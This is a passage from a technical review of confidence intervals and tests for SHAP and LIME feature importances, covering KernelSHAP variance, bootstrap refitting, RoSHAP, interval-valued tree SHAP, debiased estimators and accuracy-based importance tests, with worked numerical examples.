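Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, estimate the same kind of error without a prior. They constructed a modified version of KernelSHAP that is exactly unbiased and whose variance provably falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled coalitions. In their experiments, the original version had negligible bias, much lower variance and the same $1/n$ pattern, so they recommend keeping it and estimating its variance in batches. The software computes SHAP values from several separate batches of $m$ coalitions, measures how much they vary, and scales the result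 to the full run:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac{m}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_m).$$

If estimates of one covariate's SHAP value from batches of 500 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.04, an estimate from 8,000 coalitions has a standard deviation of $0.04\sqrt{500/8000}=0.01$. Its 95% interval is then about ±0.02.

Covert and Lee also use the variance to decide when to stop sampling. They continue until the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values. If that gap is 0.8, the standard deviation must fall to 0.008, which takes about 12,500 coalitions in this example. Pairing each coalition with its complement (the covariates it leaves out) made the original method about nine times faster on average across four datasets.

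Like BayesSHAP's interval, this one is for the SHAP values of one fitted model with one background sample. Covert and Lee apply the same approach to SAGE, the importance score based on accuracy, by drawing a random case along with each coalition. But if the cases always come from the same 1,000 people, that interval also shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows. TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions, so its corresponding interval has zero width.

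### More perturbations, same patients

Take the BayesLIME example above, with $s^2=0.02$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. With $N$ artificial points, the standard deviation of a coefficient is $0.4/\sqrt N$. Suppose the classifier was trained on 700 patients, and that retraining it on another 700 would change the coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.05. The last column of the table shows how often the BayesLIME interval would contain the average coefficient over all such training samples:

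| Artificial points | Patients | BayesLIME interval | Interval that also covers the training sample | Coverage of the BayesLIME interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | ±0.078 | ±0.126 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 700 | ±0.025 | ±0.101 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 700 | ±0.008 | ±0.098 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | ±0.0008 | ±0.098 | 1% |

With a million points, the researcher knows LIME's result for this classifier almost exactly. But the interval has become nearly useless for drawing conclusions about patients in general, because the classifier was still trained on data from the same 700 people. Halving the ±0.098 would take roughly four times as many patients.

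### Bootstrap refitting

To measure the uncertainty from the training sample, a researcher would ideally repeat the study many times with new patients. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing new samples from the existing one:

1. Draw $n$ patients at random from the $n$ in the training sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train the classifier on this bootstrap sample, from the beginning.
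3. Compute the SHAP values or LIME coefficients of the new model.
4. Record the summary of interest, such as the mean absolute SHAP value of each covariate.
5. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each summary as a 95% interval.

If a researcher keeps the original model and resamples only the patients it explains, the interval reflects variation in which patients are sampled but leaves out variation from refitting the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem for a different kind of estimate. Resampling the finished predictions leaves out the variation from refitting, so the intervals are too narrow.

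Refitting should repeat every step that used the data, including tuning and covariate selection. In the hip-surgery study described earlier, a selection algorithm discarded hypothermia before the researchers fitted the final model. Bootstrapping only that final model would treat the choice of covariates as certain. During tuning, copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and validation parts of a bootstrap sample, which makes overfitted models look good. Keeping all copies of a patient in the same part prevents this.

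A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the patients in the original sample. In the hip-surgery study, that would be about 20 of the 31 readmitted patients. A flexible classifier may therefore learn less from a bootstrap sample than from the original, even though both have 720 rows.

Researchers also use the word "bootstrap" for other procedures. Huang and Huang (2023), in *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations*, trained XGBoost 10,000 times on data from 918 patients to predict heart disease. Each run used a random 70% of the patients for training, drawn without replacement, and the rest for testing. Chest pain was the most important covariate, and its gain (its share of the improvement from the trees' splits) ranged from 0.225 to 0.456 across the runs. For a simple average, the spread over random 70% subsets is only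 about 65% of the standard error for the full sample, because the subsets share most of their patients. But the range from the lowest to the highest of 10,000 results is much wider than a 95% interval. Huang and Huang also plotted SHAP values but gave no ranges for them.

### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use bootstrap refitting to rank covariates. In each run, they train a model on a bootstrap sample, compute SHAP values for the patients left out of that sample, and add up the absolute values for each covariate. The score for covariate $j$ is

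$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the other totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. The score rewards covariates that are both important and stable. A covariate with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 scores only 40. This can be a sensible way to choose genes for an expensive follow-up experiment, but the score is neither an interval nor an estimate of the strength of an association.

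In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 covariates, ten of them related to the outcome, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12, both with 1,000 runs and with only ten. A single SHAP run did worse and ranked the covariate with the strongest signal 669th, with an importance of 0.00. But that covariate's importance was never zero in the 1,000 bootstrap runs, and XGBoost's own gain score ranked it fifth. The single run was therefore either a very unlikely result or different from the bootstrap runs in some other way, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of RoSHAP.

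Xiang and colleagues also prove that a covariate's total importance is approximately normal, which they use to justify running fewer refits. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different patients are independent. This is unrealistic, because a training sample that makes the model rely more on age will raise the importance of age for most patients. Their plots of the simulated totals are better evidence. Two of the three they show look normal and the third is slightly skewed. Even if the totals are normal, a standard deviation estimated from ten refits has an error of about 24%.

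The strongest motivation for RoSHAP comes from data on 72 leukaemia patients and 7,129 genes. Three random train-test splits all led to perfect predictions, but the three most important genes were different each time. With 500 refits, only about eight genes had more than a small contribution. Xiang and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked covariates predict well, but not whether any interval has its stated coverage. They account for variation in the data and leave the randomness of the models to future work.

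### Interval-valued SHAP for trees

Refitting a large model hundreds of times can be slow. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, instead keep the tree and ask how its SHAP values would change if a few more patients, with unknown outcomes, arrived in its leaves. If $n$ of the $N$ patients in a leaf have the disease, the leaf predicts a risk of $n/N$. After $m$ new patients arrive, the risk lies somewhere in

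$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the new patients has the disease, and the upper limit assumes that they all do. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf predictions, so an algorithm can quickly find the lowest and highest SHAP values for any way of distributing the new patients over the leaves. A less cautious version averages over random ways of distributing them.

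In one example, a tree predicts that a patient does not have diabetes. With two new patients, the sizes of the main SHAP values have these intervals:

| Covariate | Size of SHAP value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and body mass index are clearly more important than age in this tree, but the order of those two is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues add that overlapping intervals do not prove that an order is unstable, because the two limits may come from different distributions of the new patients. It is better to compute an interval for the difference in importance between two covariates. The same applies to a bootstrap, where the researcher can record the difference in each refit.

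These intervals are much narrower than ordinary confidence intervals. If 20 of the 60 patients in a leaf have the disease, the predicted risk is 33%. Adding two new patients could move it to between 32% and 35%, whereas the usual 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 45%. Refitting the tree could also change its splits, which this method holds fixed.

Zhu and colleagues compared the lengths of their intervals with the range of SHAP values over 100 bootstrap refits. For random forests, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.92 on four datasets. For single trees, it was only 0.36 to 0.57, probably because a small change in the data can change the whole structure of a tree. So for forests, the method is a fast way to find the least stable SHAP values. But the test doesn't measure coverage, because the rank correlation would be the same if every interval were ten times too short.

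A second test used the lower limits as an importance score, to avoid crediting uninformative covariates that have many categories. The score separated informative from uninformative covariates with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SHAP and 0.85 for SHAP values computed on patients left out of training.

### Which method covers which source?

| Source of uncertainty | Methods that cover it | What reduces it |
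|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations or coalitions | BayesLIME, BayesSHAP, KernelSHAP variance | More perturbations or coalitions |
| Background sample | Recomputing SHAP with new background samples | A larger background sample |
| Cases averaged over | Resampling the explained cases | Explaining more cases |
| Training sample | Bootstrap refitting, including RoSHAP; interval-valued SHAP in part | More training cases |
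| Random seed | Retraining with new seeds; bootstrap refitting if the seed also changes | Averaging over models |
| Model class | Comparing several classes | Data that rule out some of the classes |
| Systematic error in the fitted model | None of these | A better model or a debiased estimator |

### Why can a bootstrap interval miss the truth?

Suppose the true log odds ratio for a covariate is 1.0, and a researcher estimates it as a difference in SHAP values. The model's settings shrink the estimate to 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from sample to sample. Each bootstrap refit uses the same settings, so it shrinks the association in the same way. The resulting interval typically runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and only about 15% of such intervals across repeated samples would contain the true value. Using 10,000 refits instead of 1,000 would estimate the interval's endpoints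 more precisely but would not correct the shrinkage.

This kind of shrinkage is normal in flexible classifiers. Boosted trees learn in small steps, have limited depth and usually stop early, because otherwise they would fit noise. Researchers tune these settings to predict well for individual patients, which means accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Averaging SHAP values over many patients then removes much of the variance but may not remove the bias.

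More data may not solve the problem. For many flexible methods, bias falls more slowly than the standard deviation as the sample grows. Suppose that 16 times as many patients divide the standard deviation by four but the bias only by two:

| Training patients | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 128,000 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 2% |

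The interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks, so it gets worse with every step even though the estimate improves. Whitehouse and colleagues describe this problem for averages such as the mean squared SHAP value. A plug-in estimate uses the fitted SHAP values in place of the true ones, and it is very sensitive to errors in the fitted values. The usual normal interval would be valid only if the fitted values approached the true ones faster than even a correctly specified parametric model allows.

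Another problem with mean absolute SHAP is that a reader can't use its bootstrap interval to test for an association. Mean absolute SHAP can't be negative, so the interval nearly always excludes zero, even when there is no association. Suppose a normally distributed covariate with a standard deviation of 1 has no association with the outcome, but a logistic regression estimates its coefficient as 0.05, with a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary 95% interval for the coefficient, −0.15 to 0.25, correctly includes zero, but the bootstrap interval for the mean absolute SHAP value runs from about 0.003 to 0.20.

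Bootstrap methods can also differ widely in coverage. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) tested several ways of computing intervals for a prediction model's performance. For calibration, two methods had close to 95% coverage when there were enough events per variable, while others had coverage near zero on the same simulated data. The study did not examine SHAP, but it shows that using the bootstrap does not by itself make a procedure valid.

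The interval of 0.5 to 0.9 is still reasonable for the narrower purpose of showing how the SHAP difference varies among models trained with this procedure on samples of this size.

### An example with ranks

Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, used bootstrap refitting more carefully than most applied papers discussed so far. They studied 1,961 middle-aged and older people in Mexico, 78.7% of whom had a slow gait, a weak grip or poor balance. None of their flexible classifiers predicted this better than logistic regression with 20 covariates, which had an AUC of 0.751. They therefore applied SHAP to a logistic regression, refitted it 1,000 times, and reported an interval for each covariate's rank:

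| Covariate | Mean absolute SHAP | Rank | 95% bootstrap interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.301 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Sex | 0.186 | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| Height | 0.165 | 3 | 2 to 6 |
| Body mass index | 0.043 | 12 | 8 to 20 |

Age came first in at least 97.5% of the refits, so its position hardly depends on which people were in the sample. Body mass index could plausibly rank anywhere from eighth to last. A plot without intervals would have shown it in twelfth place, apparently ahead of eight other covariates.

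The interval is wide partly because the model also contains weight, height, waist measurements and the product of body mass index and age, which makes the separate contribution of each hard to estimate. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues therefore also added up the SHAP values within groups of covariates. The body measurements together had an importance of 0.272, close to the 0.317 for age and sex.

The paper reports a concordance of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the rankings of its 50 cross-validation models. This high agreement is compatible with the interval of 8 to 20, because any two of those models share about nine tenths of their training data and so agree more than models from separate samples would. The bootstrap is the better guide to how the ranking might change in a new study.

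Even these intervals leave out some uncertainty. SHAP has an exact formula for logistic regression, and the researchers used the full sample as the background, so they didn't have to sample coalitions. But they considered only one model class in the SHAP analysis, which they list as a limitation. They also deliberately chose the strongest penalty whose prediction error was within one standard error of the best. The penalty spreads credit over correlated covariates and makes the ranks more stable, but it also shrinks the coefficients. The bootstrap intervals reflect the gain in stability but not the bias from this shrinkage. With boosted trees, the intervals would probably have been wider.

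### What to report with an interval

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend that cancer researchers report bootstrap intervals for SHAP values and check whether explanations agree across cross-validation folds. This is good advice, but "bootstrap interval" can refer to several of the procedures above. A paper that shows an interval should also state:

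- The quantity: a SHAP value for one patient, a difference between patients, a mean absolute value or a rank, together with the version of SHAP and the scale.
- What varied: artificial points, explained cases, training patients, seeds or several of these, and how many times.
- What stayed fixed: for example the background sample, the selected covariates, the tuned settings and the model class.
- The target: the explanation of this one model, the average over models trained in the same way, or the association in the population.
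- Any evidence of coverage for that target, such as a simulation with a similar number of patients and events.

A caption could give most of this information in three sentences: "Bars show the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of mean absolute marginal SHAP, in log odds, over 1,000 bootstrap refits of XGBoost. Each refit repeated the tuning and used a new seed, but the background sample stayed the same. The intervals show variation between training samples and do not account for bias in the model."

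## Can valid confidence intervals and tests be built for SHAP?

Bootstrap intervals do not account for the bias of the fitted model. Whitehouse and colleagues estimate and subtract that bias for mean squared and mean absolute SHAP. They prove that the resulting confidence intervals have the stated coverage in large samples if several conditions hold, but some of the conditions are strict, and they do not test the intervals on data. Other methods give intervals or tests for related quantities, but they test different hypotheses, and one of them provides no information about the outcome.

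### Why is the plug-in estimate biased?

The target is the SHAP curve of the true regression function. For covariate $j$, the curve $\phi_j(x)$ is the marginal SHAP value that a perfect model would give a patient with covariates $x$. It doesn't depend on any fitted model, so two researchers using different classifiers on the same population have the same target. The mean squared SHAP value is $\theta=E[\phi_j(X)^2]$.

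A plug-in estimate uses an estimated curve $\hat\phi_j$ in place of the true one. Even if the researcher averages over an unlimited number of patients, its error is

$$E[\hat\phi_j^2]-E[\phi_j^2]=2E\bigl[\phi_j(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)\bigr]+E\bigl[(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2\bigr].$$

The last term contains the square of the error in the curve, so it quickly becomes small as the curve improves. The term before it is in proportion to the error itself, and this is what ruins the interval. The width of a confidence interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of patients. For the bias to become negligible next to it, the error in the curve would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Even a logistic regression of exactly the right form only achieves $1/\sqrt n$. (Its error is random and easy to calculate, so standard formulas can include it in the standard error. Flexible classifiers have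 no comparably simple formula.)

The bias can go in either direction. A model that shrinks every association makes the estimate too low. But if a covariate has no association with the outcome, $\phi_j$ is zero everywhere, and any noise in $\hat\phi_j$ makes the estimate too high.

### Two corrections

Whitehouse and colleagues remove the first-order error with two correction terms. For mean squared SHAP, the procedure is:

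1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, fit a classifier $\hat f$, estimate the SHAP curve $\hat\phi_j$, and estimate a weight function $\hat\alpha$, explained below.
3. Take two patients from the second half. The first has covariates $X$, and the second has covariates $X'$ and outcome $Y'$. Calculate the score

$$\hat\phi_j(X)^2+2\hat\phi_j(X)\bigl\{\psi_j(X,X';\hat f)-\hat\phi_j(X)\bigr\}+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\hat f(X')\bigr\}.$$

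4. Do this for every pair of patients, with each patient in both roles, and average the scores.

The first term of the score is the plug-in estimate. In the second term, $\psi_j(X,X';\hat f)$ is the attribution for the first patient when the second patient is the baseline. Its average over many baselines is the SHAP value that $\hat f$ gives the first patient, so the second term corrects $\hat\phi_j$ where it differs from that value. The third term corrects for errors in the fitted model by comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

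The third term is easiest to understand when the covariates are independent and the regression function is additive. The weight $\hat\alpha(X')$ is then $2\hat\phi_j(X')$. Suppose the covariate is age, and the model underestimates how much risk rises with it. Older patients, who have positive SHAP values for age, will have the outcome more often than the model predicts. Younger patients, who have negative values, will have it less often. Both differences make the correction positive, so the estimate rises.

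For example, suppose the true mean squared SHAP value is 0.0400 and the model moves every prediction a tenth of the way towards the average. All its SHAP values are then 10% too small, and the plug-in estimate is $0.81\times0.0400=0.0324$. The first correction averages zero, because $\hat\phi_j$ describes this model correctly. The second averages 0.0072 and raises the estimate to 0.0396, which reduces the error from 19% to 1%. If the standard error is 0.002 in both cases, a 95% interval around the plug-in estimate would contain the true value about 3% of the time, and one around the corrected estimate nearly 95% of the time.

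The split matters because a flexible classifier partly fits the noise in its training data. Its errors on those patients are too small, so a correction based on them would also be too small. The average runs over pairs because marginal SHAP compares one patient with others drawn at random. A second half of 350 patients has 61,075 pairs, but many of them share a patient, so the interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

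with $n=350$. The standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ reflects the choice of patients to explain, the choice of background patients and the randomness of the outcomes. None of the intervals in the previous section combined these with a correction for bias.

### How accurate must the model be?

For mean squared SHAP, the error in the estimated curve must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so it must more than halve when the number of patients grows 16-fold. For the plug-in estimate, it would have to fall to less than a quarter. Some products of errors must also shrink fast enough. For instance, the error of $\hat f$ times the error of $\hat\alpha$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so good weights can make up for a mediocre classifier.

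A rate of $n^{-1/4}$ is hard to reach with many covariates, although statisticians often describe it as ordinary for flexible methods. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, quotes a classic result that the best rate any method can guarantee for a function of $d$ covariates with $s$ derivatives is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is greater than $d/2$, so with 20 covariates the regression function would need more than ten derivatives. The result is for the worst case. If the true function is additive or depends on only a few covariates, a method that exploits this can do much better. But the researcher can't tell from one dataset whether the rate condition holds. The best available check is probably Joseph's, which is to train the model on samples of increasing size and plot how fast its error falls.

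### Overlap between real and shuffled patients

When covariates are correlated, the weight $\hat\alpha$ also has to account for the artificial patients that marginal SHAP creates. It does so with density ratios. For a set $S$ of covariates,

$$\omega_S(x)=\frac{q(x_S)\,q(x_{\bar S})}{q(x)},$$

where $q$ is the density of the covariates. The numerator is how common the combination $x$ would be if one patient supplied the covariates in $S$ and another supplied the rest. The denominator is how common it really is. A real patient with an unusual combination gets a large weight, because she is one of the few who show whether the model is right about combinations that marginal SHAP uses often.

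Whitehouse and colleagues require that every shuffled combination can also occur in reality. This condition fails in the earlier example of pregnant men, and also when one covariate is an exact copy of another. Strong correlations cause problems even when the condition holds. For example, if two binary covariates are each present in half of all patients and agree in 99% of them, the patients in whom they disagree get a ratio of 50. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such patients, and they would carry half of the total weight.

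The theorem also requires the ratio to have a finite average when raised to some power above two. The paper calls this a mild assumption, but it excludes some common situations. For two normally distributed covariates with correlation $\rho$, the average squared ratio is

$$E[\omega^2]=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}.$$

This average is 1.1 at a correlation of 0.3, 3.8 at 0.49, and infinite at 0.5 and above. Real covariates have limited ranges, so in practice the average would be very large instead of infinite, and the interval would be wide or unreliable. Many pairs of medical measurements have correlations above 0.5.

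Each way of dividing the covariates into two groups has its own ratio, so ten covariates give 511 ratios. A researcher would have to estimate them all or work with a random sample.

### The absolute value

Valid confidence intervals and tests are harder to build for mean absolute SHAP, which researchers usually report, than for mean squared SHAP. The corrections rely on the slope of the function that turns a SHAP value into importance. The square has a slope everywhere, but the slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and is undefined there. Many patients may have SHAP values at or near zero, because a covariate can be irrelevant for part of the population.

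Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|u|$ with the smooth function

$$|u|\tanh(\beta|u|),$$

where $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1. With $\beta=10$, a SHAP value of 0.5 still counts as 0.50, but a value of 0.05 counts as only 0.02. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but makes the function bend more sharply near zero, so that errors in the SHAP curve do more damage. The solution is to let $\beta$ grow with the sample at the right speed.

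That speed depends on how many patients have SHAP values close to zero. If their density there is bounded, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, and the error in the curve must shrink faster than $\beta^{-1/2}n^{-1/4}$. The error must therefore shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$, which in the worst case with 20 covariates requires the curve to have more than 30 derivatives. If the SHAP values are more concentrated around zero, the required rate moves towards $n^{-1/2}$, and the corrected estimate loses most of its advantage. Patients whose SHAP value is exactly zero add no smoothing error, because the smooth function is also zero there.

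The theory doesn't determine $\beta$ for a given sample. Both $n^{0.3}$ and $10n^{0.3}$ grow at an acceptable rate, but with 1,000 patients they give $\beta$ values of about 8 and 79. A SHAP value of 0.02, or two percentage points of risk, would count as 0.003 with the first and 0.018 with the second. A researcher who wants an interval should probably use mean squared SHAP, which doesn't require choosing $\beta$.

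### When the importance is exactly zero

The usual interval is unreliable when a covariate has no importance, which is often the most interesting hypothesis to test. If $\phi_j$ is zero for everyone, the true $\sigma$ is also zero. The estimate then approaches zero faster than $1/\sqrt n$ and is no longer normally distributed at that scale. The estimated standard error also shrinks towards zero, so the interval may be too narrow.

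The remedy is to pick a constant $c>0$ and use it in place of $\hat\sigma^2$ whenever $\hat\sigma^2$ is smaller. If the covariate is irrelevant, the interval then almost always contains zero in large samples. If the true variance is positive but below $c$, the interval is wider than necessary. A researcher can conclude that the covariate matters if the lower limit is above zero, but this test is conservative. With $c=0.01$ and 1,000 patients, the interval is at least ±0.006. A covariate that typically moves the predicted risk by five percentage points has a mean squared SHAP value of about 0.0025, so the test would usually miss it. Any positive $c$ satisfies the theorem, but a very small one would give little protection against false positives in a sample of this size. Whitehouse and colleagues list better tests of relevance among the open problems.

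### What the experiments and the theorem leave out

The paper's experiments measure how accurately a neural network learns the SHAP curve, but do not check the coverage of any interval. The simulated data had five covariates. As the number of cases rose from 500 to 20,000, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 to 0.141 with a corrected training objective and all the data used for both the regression function and the curve. Without the correction, and with the data split between the two tasks, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288.

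The correction clearly helps, but these results give little reassurance about the intervals. In the better version, the root mean squared error fell by a factor of 2.2 as the sample grew 40-fold. A rate of $n^{-1/4}$ would give a factor of 2.5. With only six repetitions, the results are compatible with that rate but show no sign of a faster one. The setting was also favourable, because the covariates were normally distributed and the method correctly assumed this when estimating the density ratios.

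Even a valid confidence interval for mean squared SHAP would not show whether a covariate raises or lowers the risk, because squaring removes the sign. Whitehouse and colleagues expect their approach to work for other smooth summaries of the SHAP curve. A summary that keeps the sign, such as the average product of a patient's age and the SHAP value for age, might qualify.

For a binary outcome, these intervals are also limited to the SHAP curve of the probability, so they don't apply to differences in SHAP values on the log-odds scale, which are the easiest to interpret as associations.

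### Intervals for one patient and tests for everyone

Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022), in *Shapley Curves*, construct an interval for the SHAP value at a single point, such as 60-year-old women with a given blood pressure. They also define their target from the true regression function, but they use conditional SHAP. They compare two estimators, both based on local linear regression, which fits a line to the cases near the point. The first runs a separate regression for every subset of the covariates, so ten covariates require 1,024 regressions. The second runs one regression on all the covariates, then averages over the covariates absent from each subset, using an estimate of their conditional distribution.

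Both methods converge at the best possible rate, and in large samples they have the same variance. The single regression has more bias, because smoothing that suits the full set of covariates is too much for a smaller set. Miftachov and colleagues expect the same problem with tree ensembles and neural networks. Ordinary SHAP software may have it too, since it also starts from one fitted model.

They prefer wild bootstrap intervals to ones based on the normal approximation, which often performs poorly in small samples. A wild bootstrap keeps the covariates fixed, creates new outcomes by multiplying each case's prediction error by a random number, and repeats the estimation. The intervals had good coverage in their simulations, so the method is better tested than the intervals for mean squared SHAP, but it is practical only with few covariates. By the formula Joseph quotes, the estimation error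 for a function of ten covariates with two derivatives shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/7}$ at best, so halving the error takes 128 times as many cases.

These intervals have a sign, but it only shows whether the covariate moves this patient's expected outcome above or below the average. Conditional SHAP can also give a nonzero value to a covariate that the regression function does not use, as Miftachov and colleagues point out, so an interval for such a covariate can correctly exclude zero.

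A pointwise interval also doesn't show whether a covariate matters for anyone. Among 200 separate 95% intervals, about ten would miss their targets on average. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, test a covariate's whole curve at once, with the null hypothesis that the curve is zero for practically everyone. The curve describes a treatment effect, which is how much a treatment changes the expected outcome for patients with given covariates, so they are testing whether the covariate helps predict who benefits. A strong risk factor may not help predict this if the treatment helps high-risk and low-risk patients equally.

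The test avoids the problem at zero importance by estimating the curve of SHAP values, which can go above or below zero, instead of their mean square, which can't be negative and so has zero at the edge of its possible values. Estimating a whole curve at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ is usually impossible, so Morzywołek and colleagues first smooth it by taking weighted averages over similar patients. With a suitable choice of weights, the smoothed curve is zero only if the original one is. They then measure the size of the estimated smoothed curve and use a bootstrap to find how large it would be by chance.

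Whitehouse and colleagues object that this kind of method estimates a substitute that may be far from the true SHAP curve. This objection matters more for the confidence bands, which are for the smoothed curve, than for the test, because the smoothed curve is zero exactly when the true curve is zero.

### Importance as a gain in accuracy

Another approach applies the Shapley formula to accuracy instead of predictions. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) define $v(S)$ as the best accuracy any model could achieve with the covariates in $S$. A covariate's importance is then the gain in accuracy from adding it to a set of other covariates, averaged over all such sets. The measure of accuracy can be the AUC, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) or one of several others.

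This target is much easier to estimate because the best model maximizes accuracy, so small errors in the fitted model barely reduce it. Moving every prediction a tenth of the way towards the average loses only 1% of the explained variance, whereas it made the plug-in estimate of mean squared SHAP 19% too low. The plug-in estimate of accuracy therefore needs no correction terms. It still needs models whose errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for every set of covariates, a condition that holds for additive models when the truth is additive.

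Fitting a model for every set would take too long. Williamson and Feng prove that sampling about as many sets as there are patients is enough. Many of the sampled sets are repeats, so fewer models need to be fitted. Their standard error includes the noise from this sampling, and they report that the method performed well in simulations. When they applied it to predicting deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar importances, as they should if the target is a property of the patients.

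The null hypothesis of zero importance is very strict, because it holds only if the covariate never improves the best possible prediction, whichever other covariates are known. In the earlier example, the outcome equals one covariate exactly, and a second covariate is a noisy copy of the first. If their correlation is 0.9, the original has an importance of 0.595, measured by $R^2$, and the copy has 0.405. The null hypothesis is therefore false for the copy, although the copy adds nothing once the original is known.

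### Removing a covariate

Removing a covariate is a simpler way to test whether it adds anything to all the others. The R package *xplainfi* implements two tests of this kind.

For the first, the researcher trains one model with the covariate and one without it, applies both to the same test patients, and checks whether the second model's errors are systematically larger. In the example above, removing the original would lower $R^2$ by 0.19, and removing the copy would not lower it. If two covariates are exact copies of each other, neither looks important, because each can replace the other.

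The null hypothesis is that these two fitted models are equally accurate on new patients. A significant result shows a conditional association only if both models are close to the best possible. Otherwise the second model may be less accurate for another reason, such as an unlucky random seed.

The second test, called conditional predictive impact, uses a single model. It replaces each test patient's value of the covariate with one drawn at random from its distribution among patients with the same values of the other covariates, then tests whether the model's errors increase. If the covariate has no association with the outcome given the others, the real and random values are interchangeable, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the average error of any model, even a bad one. A poor classifier can therefore make the test miss a real association but not find a false one. This is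 a considerable advantage over the SHAP intervals described above, which can all be wrong if the classifier is inaccurate.

The researcher must correctly specify the distribution of the covariate given the others. *xplainfi* has several ways to sample from it, including a fast one that assumes normal distributions and a slower one, based on random forests, that also handles categorical covariates. If the sampled values are unrealistic, the model's errors may increase for that reason alone.

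For example, suppose the replacement raises the error by an average of 0.004 across 1,000 test patients, and the increases have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is then 0.0016, so the average increase is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level.

Both tests use one split of the data. A researcher may instead want to know how important a covariate is to the models that an algorithm typically produces, and so train the algorithm on many random splits. The results are not independent, because the training sets overlap. For 25 splits with 90% of the cases used for training, a standard correction replaces the factor 1/25 in the variance with 1/25 + 1/9, which makes the interval almost twice as wide. *xplainfi* offers this correction for all its importance scores, but notes that nobody has examined it for refitting without a covariate. The package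 omits SAGE's own intervals, which are based on the variation between random orders of the covariates, because their coverage is unclear.

With any of these methods, testing many covariates produces false positives. If none of 20 covariates matters, testing each at the 5% level will flag one on average. The package's developers suggest controlling the chance of even one false positive in a confirmatory study, and the expected share of false positives among the flagged covariates in an exploratory one. The tests based on accuracy don't show whether an association is positive or negative.

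### Regressions that use SHAP

Two proposals do something like putting SHAP values into an ordinary regression to get standard errors, but they address different questions.

Joseph regresses the real outcome on the SHAP values, using patients who were not in the training data:

$$Y_i=\phi_0+\sum_k\beta_k\,\hat\phi_k(X_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

The coefficient $\beta_k$ is 1 if the model has learned the contribution of covariate $k$ perfectly, and about 0 if it has only learned noise. The null hypothesis is $\beta_k\le0$, and rejecting it means that what the model learned about the covariate also helps explain the outcomes of new patients.

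The coefficient $\beta_k$ shows how far the model has shrunk the slope but not the slope's direction, so it is not an association in the usual sense. For example, $\beta_k$ is 2 if the true slope is −2 and the model has learned −1, and also if the true slope is 2 and the model has learned 1. For reporting, Joseph uses each covariate's share of the total absolute SHAP value and takes the sign from a separate linear regression. That sign would be meaningless for a U-shaped relation.

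In simple cases, the test handles correlated covariates well. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, but the model learned $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$, where $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $x_1$. The regression gives $\beta_1=1.43$ and $\beta_2=0$, which correctly reflects that the outcome doesn't depend on $x_2$.

The usual standard errors treat the SHAP values as known, although they come from an estimated model. Joseph deals with this by keeping the test sample small compared with the training sample. If the model's error shrinks at the rate $m^{-\xi}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases, the test sample should have at most $m^{2\xi}$ cases. With 10,000 training cases and $\xi=1/4$, the limit is 100 test cases. The researcher can rotate cases between the two samples so that each is in a test sample once, and report the median results. However, the medians of the 95% limits form only a 90% interval.

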